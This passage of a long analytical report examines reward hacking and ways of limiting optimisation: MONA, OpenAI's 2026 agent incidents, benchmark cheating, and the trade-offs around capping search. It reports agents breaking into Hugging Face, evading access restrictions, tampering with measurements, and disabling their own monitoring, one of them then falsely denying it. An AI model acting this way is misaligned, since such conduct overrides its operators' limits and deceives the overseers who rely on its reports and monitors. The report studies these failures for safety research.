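Approval stops protecting against multi-step hacks if it depends on outcomes. In one version of Loan Applications, a separate, unchanging copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the summary earned approval based on whether that decision was right. The agent soon learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

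*MONA* ranks several sources of approval by how safe they are likely to be. The safest is an overseer who approves of a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, since it rules out plans that the overseer could understand but not carry out. The researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the step would be if the agent continued.

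Asking a more powerful predictor is riskier. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. At the far end of the ranking, the overseer waits for the real result and rewards the step based on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Heath tested a less ideal overseer in Camera Dropbox. Two classifiers learned to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and the difference between their predictions served as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Building the classifiers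 also required knowing what the hack looked like, whereas Google DeepMind designed MONA for cases in which the overseer does not know this. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether imperfect approval is safe, but it suggests that useful approval may be hard to learn.

### Hacks that remain possible

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit into one step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but the shorter horizon did not. An agent can also use a single step to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good, so MONA still depends on the overseer's judgement of individual steps. The designers think single steps are easier to judge and usually do less damage, if developers keep them small. MONA would offer little protection if one step consisted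 of writing and running a large program.

A shorter horizon does not guarantee safer behaviour either. *MONA* includes a counterexample with two three-step paths, worth 91 and −91 in total. The rewards could be, for example, 1, −10 and 100 on the first path and −1, 10 and −100 on the second. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second, so the more short-sighted agent happens to get the higher long-run reward.

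An agent could find a hack by accident in the same way. If the steps that set up the hack happen to earn good reward or approval on their own, a short-sighted agent will take them, and may then be close enough to the hack to exploit it. The researchers therefore could not prove that a given horizon rules out every hack that takes longer than that horizon. They argue that an agent is much less likely to find a hack by accident than by searching for high final scores. This seems right for elaborate hacks but less certain for simple ones.

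The limit also applies only to training, not to what the agent thinks about. A capable model could reason within one step about its future and choose an action that commits its later selves to a plan. MONA does not reward this, but a model might acquire the tendency elsewhere, such as in earlier training. MONA's designers consider this a reasonable concern and trace it largely to Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*.

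### Adjusting the horizon, and what it costs

Developers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. The agent then learns from the rewards for the next M steps, plus approval for where those steps lead. This is a stricter limit than a low discount factor. With γ = 0.5, a reward of a million that arrives 20 steps later still adds about 0.95 to the value of an action now, whereas a cut-off at ten steps removes it from the target altogether. (It can still have an indirect effect, because it shapes the agent's later actions, and those affect what the agent earns within the ten steps.)

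In Camera Dropbox, agents with longer horizons were more likely to hack. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors some horizons gave good results without hacking. The range of safe horizons was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes. A developer would therefore want to set the horizon just below the length of the shortest serious hack, but nobody knows that length for a real task, so the developer has to guess cautiously.

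The main drawback of a short horizon is that the agent will not learn good plans that the overseer cannot appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it, and rejecting such moves has no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the proxy is unreliable, a plan that no expert understands may be brilliant or may be a hack, and an agent trained with MONA will not learn either kind.

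MONA can still produce agents that outperform their overseers. If approval equals the long-run reward an expert would go on to earn after each action, an agent that perfectly optimises MONA's target will earn at least as much as the expert. Unlike simple imitation, it improves on the expert one step at a time.

In an online discussion of *MONA*, a reader worried that a computer-using agent trained this way would learn actions that impress a judge but accomplish nothing. One of the designers replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. An overseer might carelessly approve of a click on the menu link, but would then see the mistake and approve of going back, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. The designer also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many simple errors.

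For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA, unless even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. Suppose an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the code. If developers penalise the agent for setting off the scanner, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA would not teach this, because compressing the code would not look useful to the overseer.

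*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests a way to recover the lost performance. MONA might produce an agent that cares only about the reward credited to its current action. In deployment, developers could set approval to zero and tell the agent that every action is now rewarded according to the final result. Its actions would then work together as an ordinary agent's do, but the agent might be less dangerous, since it could hardly seize control from people in one action. This is speculative, and according to the essay, the difficulty of collusion between actions is little reassurance. The change would also restore the incentive for multi-step hacks, because early steps would again be rewarded for helping to inflate the final score.

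### How far ordinary training already looks ahead

Much of the training behind chatbots is already short-sighted in MONA's sense. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the usual training on human preferences as a one-step problem, in which the model gives a single reply and receives a score for it. The model therefore gets no reward for steering the user towards an easier question later.

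But that one step can be long. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and the final score affects all of them. An agent's task has many steps, and the usual settings don't limit the horizon. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, and many setups give a single reward at the end. Every action then gets full credit for the final result, so the horizon grows whenever developers train agents on longer tasks.

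Lowering γ alone has drawbacks. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 at the end of a 5,000-token answer is worth about 0.007 at the start, so training favours short answers. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that too low a discount factor on the reward for correct answers hurt performance, because the model quickly abandoned approaches that did not seem to lead straight to a correct answer. Those experiments lacked MONA's overseer, whose rewards for promising early steps are meant to make up for the lost foresight.

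Some developers limit the number of turns an agent may take, which is a different kind of horizon from MONA's. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that a long fixed limit helped agents learn tasks involving several apps, but made training unstable on another benchmark. A turn limit rules out hacks that need more turns than it allows, but the final score still rewards every step of a hack that fits within the limit.

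## AI agents in 2026: what hard optimisation has looked like in use

If the argument from Goodhart's law is right, a system that passed its tests will start to exploit the gap between its score and its designers' goal once it searches harder than it did in testing. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cases in which its agents overstepped their limits while pursuing a task. Most of the facts come from OpenAI, but outside researchers examined the largest case.

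### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. One of the tests, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a piece of hidden data as proof that it broke in. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do, and ran the agents in an environment it believed was isolated. Between July 11 and 13, agents from these tests broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

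Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that were already well established on the board when it began.

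OpenAI's first public account, reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), described models that had become "hyperfocused" on obtaining the test solution. METR's investigators came to a somewhat different view, that the agents seemed to be looking less for the answers than for how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt, adds that some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining credentials that all the agents could use.

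The agents hardly needed the answers, because within four hours they had found a shortcut that produced the right answer to any task. They held back from using it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each answer. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the shortcut would have earned a perfect score. The agents spent days of work, including much of the attack, trying to defeat a check that did not exist. This counts against trying to prevent reward hacking only by making the proxy stricter, because the agents' belief that the proxy was stricter than it was led them to look further afield for a way to cheat.

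Misunderstanding explains little of this. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway.

The investigation has limits. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and they found it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching its records for use of the board or signs of intrusion, so the researchers could not compare these agents with others that had the same tasks but kept to the rules.

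### Impossible tasks, large budgets and many agents

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw does not actually let anyone in. The test's creators did not intend this, and METR reports their estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

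(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

An agent with an impossible task is like a satisficer whose threshold no ordinary plan can meet. ExploitGym tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so the agents gained nothing by doing better than a pass, but this bounded goal did not restrain them.

OpenAI also varied how much reasoning its agents could do, in some cases allowing far more than its products do. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and end up on the message board. Because OpenAI set these limits, this is better evidence of the effect of working longer than the comparison between tasks, where the harder ones also took longer.

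However, the total can rise with time even if an agent's conduct never gets worse. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each hour of work, it will break at least one in about 10% of 10-hour runs and 63% of 100-hour runs. Evidence that long effort makes an agent more willing to cheat would need to include a rise in the hourly chance during a run. OpenAI gives some support for such a rise, saying that agents often turned to less acceptable methods as time went on. The difference matters to a developer choosing a limit, because ten separate 10-hour runs are as risky as one 100-hour run if the hourly chance is constant, but safer if it climbs during a run.

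The number of agents also adds pressure. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular way to cheat, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents will find it. In ordinary best-of-n that would affect one output, but here the agents shared each discovery through the board. One agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems early on July 11, and within hours hundreds were using it.

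A limit on each agent's budget would not have contained this. The agent that started the board later handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then directed much of the research into cheating. A quantilizer that chooses afresh at every step has a similar problem, because limiting each choice does not limit their combined effect.

### Persistence in everyday work

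OpenAI had already seen a milder version of this in internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving some staff access to a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When a restriction blocked this model, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

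In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. It was working on a public benchmark whose own rules asked for results on the website GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules, spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job. They seem to have had much the same inclination and less persistence, which is what the argument from Goodhart's law would lead one to expect. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught the problem either. (The models may of course have differed in other ways.)

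Part of OpenAI's remedy suggests another cause. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. If forgetting was the main cause, long runs were dangerous because the model lost track of its instructions, rather than because it was searching too hard. OpenAI also added tests based on the incidents, and a monitor that follows each whole run. It reported no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but because it made these changes together, nobody can say how much the training contributed.

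Two cases from October 2026 look different from the earlier ones because the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on October 3 an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the other case, discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program removed its monitoring so that the program would match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring.

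OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off.

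"Over-persistence" seems a poor description of what is publicly known, since neither account mentions a long search or repeated attempts to get past an obstacle. The agents applied a narrow instruction too broadly. An agent with a small budget could do that just as easily, so a cap on effort would probably not have helped. The false denial is harder to explain as overzealousness. A test could give agents many programs to move, each with several parts that the reference version lacks. Agents that removed the monitoring about as often as the other parts would merely be overzealous, but removing it more often, or lying about it more often, would show a real tendency to evade monitoring.

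### Faking speed

Incidents like these have no control group, but *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. Each agent gets a small language model, one graphics processor and two hours to make the model answer requests as fast as possible. The score is the speed relative to a simple baseline, so it has no upper limit. The resulting server must keep at least 95% of the baseline's accuracy on 500 questions, and a separate AI judge looks for cheating. When people checked 50 of the judge's decisions, they found one violation it had missed and no false accusations.

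The researchers recorded 180 runs by 15 combinations of model and software.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 117 | 65.0% |
| Failed or did not finish the accuracy check | 34 | 18.9% |
| Server did not work | 18 | 10.0% |
| Judge found cheating | 11 | 6.1% |

One of the 11 servers recorded a speed of 118 million tokens per second because the agent had subverted the measurement. The server passed the accuracy check with 122 correct answers when it needed 121.6. The prompt prohibited tampering with the evaluation, among other things, and instructed the agents to keep improving until time ran out. The surrounding software restarted any agent that stopped early.

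The researchers blame optimisation pressure and the unlimited score. That is plausible, but they did not test it by running the same task with a capped score. Their other findings suggest that agents can cheat without first searching exhaustively. Some agents cheated even though there was little searching overall. The median run tried only one non-standard configuration in two hours, and 94% of runs ended up with the same serving program.

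Three automatic search programs that used no language model did better. The best made the model 11.5 times as fast as the baseline, compared with 8.1 times for the best agent. The agents could install or write any software, but the search programs could only try different values of documented settings, none of which fakes a measurement. Harder optimisation did no harm in this case because the search programs had few ways to raise the score without achieving the goal.

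The researchers also varied the time limit, using three older Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.92 times the baseline speed with one hour, 2.96 with two, 2.92 with four and 2.81 with eight. Claude Opus 4.5 peaked at 3.37 with two hours and fell to 3.24 with eight. Longer time limits produced more failed or invalid runs, including some that the judge flagged for reward hacking.

The pattern resembles the rise and fall of true quality under best-of-n, but it is weak evidence of that effect. Each two-hour average has a standard error of about 1, many times larger than the decline. The averages also do not show how much of the decline came from cheating, because a broken server and a faked one both count as 1.

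### Pressure during training

Agents that cheat without searching hard may have learned to do so during training. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that cheating had increased as it went on. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward, so training strengthened the habit. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was again rewarded.

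Impossible training tasks are especially damaging because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, and only cheating earns one on a task with no honest solution. If an agent cheats on 1% of its attempts at such a task, all of its reward comes from those attempts. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says that the scale of training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution.

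OpenAI had also deliberately trained for persistence. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI describing the main model in the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and trained for persistence and for work with other agents. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to this model and 5% to Sol. That fits the view that training for persistence mattered more than size, but proving it would also require the number of agents launched from each model.

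Some of the agents' behaviour in use is hard to explain as the pursuit of a high score. Several deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for other agents. An agent that cared only about its own result would not do this unless it had already given up hope of passing, as some had. OpenAI thinks the behaviour carried over from training with an official teamwork tool, where helping other agents is beneficial, to agents that should have been working separately. Its review found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady during one training run, while serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

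Wang and colleagues propose a general account in which a model rewarded for small shortcuts can learn to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and will then look for weaknesses in the evaluator in any setting. The agents' preoccupation with a check that did not exist fits this account well.

Pressure in training therefore affects how readily a model cheats, and pressure in use affects how many chances it gets and how far it can go. A cap on use cannot remove a habit learned in training, but it can limit the damage. A model that probes for weaknesses needs time to find one. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour getting around its restrictions, and it would not have had that much time in a shorter run.

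### Telling the explanations apart

Weak containment clearly contributed to the break-in. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on June 27 about agents in an earlier run, and staff advised that they did not need to stop the run. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7 after fixing the weakness it knew about, and agents found another within days. Weak containment explains why the agents succeeded, but it does little to explain why they tried to break in.

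The best evidence about instructions comes from a later OpenAI experiment, which measured how often a model attacked surrounding systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI tested the model first with the brief, generic instructions it uses for research, then with the instructions and software its customers get. In preliminary results, the customer version could lower the rate more than a hundredfold. That version encourages models to stay within bounds and avoid harm. So the agents in July had clear rules about how to solve the task, but may have had too little guidance about everything else. The drop counts heavily against the claim that strong pressure makes such behaviour inevitable.

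Better alignment training helps too. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its newer model GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misconduct. Even so, it was an Astra agent that removed its monitoring and denied doing so.

These causes can all be at work together. As a rough guide,

expected violations = violations per agent per hour × hours × number of agents.

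Training and instructions mostly affect the rate, while limits on use affect how long agents run and how many there are. If developers halve the rate but let agents run for twice as long, the total stays the same. Having 100 times as many agents doing the same work would cancel out a hundredfold improvement in the rate. The formula doesn't account for agents learning from one another, which would make large groups worse.

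To find out which cause matters most, a developer would need to change one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much optimisation in use | Give the same model short and long budgets on the same impossible tasks | Violations per hour rise with the time already spent |
| Poor alignment training | Retrain the model without the exercises that rewarded cheating | Violations fall at every budget |
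| Unclear or forgotten instructions | Repeat the limits throughout a long run | Violations nearly vanish, even with large budgets |
| Weak containment | Close the known routes out and count attempts as well as successes | Attempts become rare, not just successes |

OpenAI's new test already counts attacks on surrounding systems, so the company could try the first and third of these just by changing the budget or the prompt. Retraining a large model costs far more. A cheaper alternative would be to run the test with a fixed budget on copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

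## What a limit costs in usefulness: Google DeepMind's assessment and machine-checked mathematics

Shorter runs and fewer agents would probably mean fewer violations, but also fewer solved problems. OpenAI says the persistence that lets its long-running models solve difficult problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have weighed this trade-off and oppose a general cap.

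### Google DeepMind's case against a general cap

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of tasks. Its first proposal for dealing with reward hacking is better oversight, since developers who recognise bad behaviour can penalise it during training. Limited optimisation is meant to prevent the hacks developers would miss, by keeping the agent from searching hard enough to find them.

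The researchers consider three kinds of limit. The first is on the amount of optimisation, as in satisficers and quantilizers. They reject it in a single sentence, saying they do not expect it to be cost-effective because it "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities". Ingenious plans that people would welcome and ingenious plans that exploit the score may both take a lot of searching to find, so a cap makes both rarer.

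The Google DeepMind researchers are more hopeful about limiting an agent's certainty. One way is *minimax regret*, a rule that chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the best result available in a situation and the result the agent gets. Suppose a bold plan is worth 10 if the proxy is reliable and 0 if it is not, while a cautious plan is worth 8 if the proxy is reliable and 7 if it is not. An agent that is 90% sure of the proxy and maximises expected value chooses the bold plan (9 against 7.9). Minimax regret chooses the cautious plan, because its largest regret is 2 and the bold plan's is 7. In their purest forms, such rules also reduce performance a lot, but the researchers think it may be possible to reduce this loss and keep the safety benefit.

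The third kind limits the planning horizon. Google DeepMind favours *MONA*, in which an overseer's approval replaces rewards from later steps. It acknowledged that most of these methods had not been tried in frontier systems, with MONA the notable exception.

The case against a cap on the amount of optimisation concerns the cap's form and includes no measurement of how much usefulness would be lost. Whether a cap is worthwhile depends on numbers that the paper does not give. Suppose a cap lowers the value of an agent's work by 10% and prevents a disaster that would destroy 1,000 times the value of one task. If the disaster would otherwise happen once in 5,000 tasks, the cap saves an average of 0.2 of a task's value per task and loses 0.1, so it is worth having. If the disaster would happen once in 50,000 tasks, the cap saves only 0.02 and is not worth having. The researchers recommend measuring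 such trade-offs in conditions as close as possible to real use.

Google DeepMind's options for safer design include limiting the amount of optimisation by reducing exploration during training. This can stop a model from discovering hacks, but it also reduces the model's chance of finding creative solutions.

What they mainly rely on is a combination of three other things:

- Amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people to judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. In a debate, for example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers.
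- Robust training, which adds the kinds of input that make a model misbehave.
- Monitoring, in which a cheap system screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a better one. Restrictions on what the model can access support this.

The evidence for these alternatives was also mixed. In one set of experiments that the paper reviews, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge, a weaker model, directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In another, training models to debate improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. A developer who rejects a cap because it is unproven and makes the system less useful is therefore choosing alternatives that may preserve more usefulness but are also only partly proven.

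Google DeepMind does not seem to have changed its mind. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that the 2025 paper "remains the best place to read our overarching vision". They describe MONA as an alternative to strengthening the overseer, and do not return to a general cap. Most of their team's work on oversight still goes into debate, and much of it is unpublished. Monitoring has become more important. They argue that a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a very difficult task, so a monitor that reads the reasoning should learn something useful, but they are also preparing for models whose reasoning nobody can read. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) describes a related plan to control which tools and data agents can use, in case alignment fails.

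### How a bound on harm limits rare successes

The same guarantee that limits a quantilizer's harmful actions also limits its chance of returning a rare, useful solution. If a single draw from the base distribution gives a particular solution with probability p, a q-quantilizer returns that solution with probability at most p/q. When q = 0.01, a one-in-a-million solution therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being returned.

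A real example is AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. The table uses this figure as the move's base probability.

| q | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million solution | Highest chance of AlphaGo's move | Most that any harmful action's probability can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10 times |
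| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 100% | 10,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 times |

No value of q gives a high chance of the one-in-a-million solution and a small multiplier on harm.

But the same limit affects some tasks more than others. If the base model solves a task with probability p per attempt, and the proxy ranks the correct solutions at the top, the quantilizer solves it with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is at least q. At q = 0.01, it therefore always solves a task that the base model solves in one attempt out of 50. The limit then reduces success only on tasks where p is below q, which include the discoveries that people most hope to get from AI but not most routine work.

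Trying again does not escape the trade-off. Suppose a developer can recognise the solution and keeps drawing until it appears. With p below q, and the solution ranked at the top, this takes q/p draws on average. If harmful actions have base probability h, each draw is harmful with probability at most h/q. The expected number of harmful actions before the first success is therefore at most

(q/p) × (h/q) = h/p,

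and q has cancelled out. If p is one in a million and h is one in 100 million, that is at most 0.01 harmful actions per success, whether q is 0.1 or 0.0001. In the worst case, then, a tighter cap makes a rare success slower to obtain without making it any safer. It does reduce the harm from each attempt, which helps if people would otherwise make the same number of attempts.

The calculation assumes that every draw takes effect. A harmful draw does very little damage if it is only a draft that somebody can reject before anything acts on it, which is close to the situation in mathematics.

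### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether an initially smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that such a breakdown can happen.

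OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search, in which separate groups of agents worked on different versions of the problem, some trying to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down. The group that succeeded ran about 10,000 agents at once. It reached its solution 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and verify it. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

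If all 10,000 agents had worked for the whole 88 hours, the total would have been 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work by one agent. The true figure is lower because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through, after nearly 100 agents had solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Those agents worked for about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours in total.

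A low limit on the number of agents would have ruled out the Navier–Stokes search as OpenAI ran it, though a cap of 100 would still have allowed the Euler result. OpenAI did not try a smaller Navier–Stokes search, so nobody knows how much of the effort was necessary. The model was also much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and staff passed useful ideas between groups. The quantilizer's p/q limit can't be used to work out how much effort was necessary either, because it applies to a single selection from a fixed base distribution, and these agents built on one another's work.

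The proof checker made such a hard search reasonable. Optimising a proxy as hard as possible loses nothing if the proxy has no errors, and a sound proof checker has none for a fixed mathematical statement. Any argument that passes the checker is a proof, however strange it is and however many candidates the agents tried. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

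People still have to choose the statement to be proved. The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one of them settles it. OpenAI's agents proved the two in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This did not settle whether a fluid can break down without one, so for a mathematician who cared mainly about that question, the official wording was only a proxy for it. The gap is easy to see because experts can read the statement and decide whether it is the one they want, which they cannot do with the millions of numbers inside a reward model.

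The checker also covers only the proof, not what the agents did while looking for it. July's cybersecurity tests also had a definite criterion for success, and hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face anyway. Larger searches make this problem worse. At a rate of one violation per 100,000 agent-hours, a search of 880,000 agent-hours would lead to about nine. OpenAI did not limit how hard the mathematics agents could search, but it restricted what they could reach. It gave them a stored copy of the internet and kept the isolation and monitoring that it uses for all its frontier evaluations.

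### Matching the limit to the proxy

This suggests allowing strong search where people can verify the result and limiting it where the proxy is doubtful. Google DeepMind's approach already includes part of this idea, since it does not require amplified oversight when a program can verify the desired behaviour.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a formula for the cases in between. It sets the strength of their penalty on moving away from the starting policy at

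λ = σ × √(1 − ρ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under that policy and ρ is the proxy's correlation with the true reward. The penalty is 0.87σ when ρ is 0.5, 0.44σ when it is 0.9 and 0.14σ when it is 0.99. With a perfect proxy it disappears. The weakness is in estimating ρ, because a sample of ordinary behaviour may miss rare, large errors, and the developer would then set the penalty too low.

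Their experiments also give some idea of how much a limit reduces usefulness on fairly realistic tasks. In four of their five simulations, they trained one policy directly on the true reward, which is impossible in practice but shows roughly how much improvement was available. The table gives the share of that improvement that each penalty achieved at the strength that worked best.

| Task | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
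|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 70% | 84% |
| Pandemic restrictions | 1% | 11% |
| Insulin dosing | −3% | 86% |
| Watering tomatoes | 18% | 124% |

(The last figure exceeds 100% because training on the true reward did not find the best policy.)

The loss in usefulness therefore varies widely between tasks. With the better penalty, the traffic and insulin programs lost about 15% of the possible improvement, while the pandemic program lost nearly 90%, probably because good pandemic policies look very different from the one it started with. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the strength of the penalty alone. These losses are measured against a policy trained on the true reward. When the developer had only the proxy, the right limit improved results considerably, because training without one did worse than not training at all.

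The researchers did not train such a policy for the fifth task, a chatbot. They used a larger reward model in place of the true reward and found that it too could be hacked under enough optimisation pressure. A checker that seems reliable may be reliable only at the pressures people have tried.

Much valuable work is in that position. A program's tests resemble a proof checker in that they run automatically and give a definite answer, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. A developer who classed all programming as verifiable would allow strong search against a proxy that models can already exploit. It would be safer to reserve that class for programs with a complete formal specification and treat ordinary tests as a good but imperfect proxy.

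### Bounded tasks and resources

A developer can also limit the system's task instead of its search. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this *bounded autonomy*. The system carries out well-defined tasks with clearly defined resources, more like a tool or a service than an independent agent. The researchers think this loses fairly little usefulness, since inventing cures or dealing with climate change takes deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. One of their examples is a self-driving car that does all the driving, while the passenger chooses the destination and can tell it to stop at any time. For coding agents, they suggest letting the agent read the internet but write only to a short list of sites.

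The main drawback of these limits is that they take up people's attention. Somebody has to define each task and approve the important steps, and users who get too many approval requests will resist them or stop reading them. A limit on access also works only if the system can't get around it, and OpenAI's long-running model got around one.

In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz takes the idea further by proposing limits on what a system is able to do. The system should be good enough at some things to bring large benefits and too poor at others to cause a catastrophe. Developers would have to state how large its effects could be, and how easily people could interrupt them, both inside and outside its field of work. For example, a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs would need to understand chemistry and design experiments,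 but should have little skill at persuading people or copying itself to other computers. It would favour drugs similar to ones already tested, because searching too hard might find something that scores well and turns out to be disastrous. A person or a non-AI program would check each experiment before it ran.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that a narrow system can be very valuable, but it's less clear that narrow systems can do everything people want. Mateusz supports the idea partly with the uneven abilities of models from early 2025, such as one that could answer doctoral-level questions but not play noughts and crosses perfectly, though this is now weak evidence. He also accepts that in medicine and software the useful abilities are often hard to separate from the dangerous ones. He rules out fields where the possible harm is great and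 people understand too little to set bounds, such as automating alignment research as a whole.

### The reply from those who favour a cap

Supporters of a general cap can accept the p/q calculation and still think the cap is worth the lost usefulness. Most tasks do not need a one-in-a-million solution. When one does, developers can raise p instead of lowering q. If a better base model finds the solution once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a million, the chance of getting it at q = 0.01 rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. This works only if the improvement doesn't also make harmful actions more likely, which developers can't assume because training is also a form of optimisation.

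They can also point out that Google DeepMind's preferred methods do not fully replace a cap. Limited optimisation was supposed to help when oversight misses a hack, and better oversight only makes such cases rarer. Monitoring may catch some of the remaining hacks if the monitor does not share the overseer's blind spots. MONA covers multi-step hacks but not single-step ones.

Another worry about selective limits is that somebody has to decide how reliable each proxy is. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and this applies to that decision too. The people deciding will often want the stronger search, especially if a competitor is already using it, and they can get it by calling a doubtful proxy reliable. A single cap is cruder but harder to dispute, and it is easier for an outsider to check because counting agents or hours takes less judgement than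 assessing a proxy.

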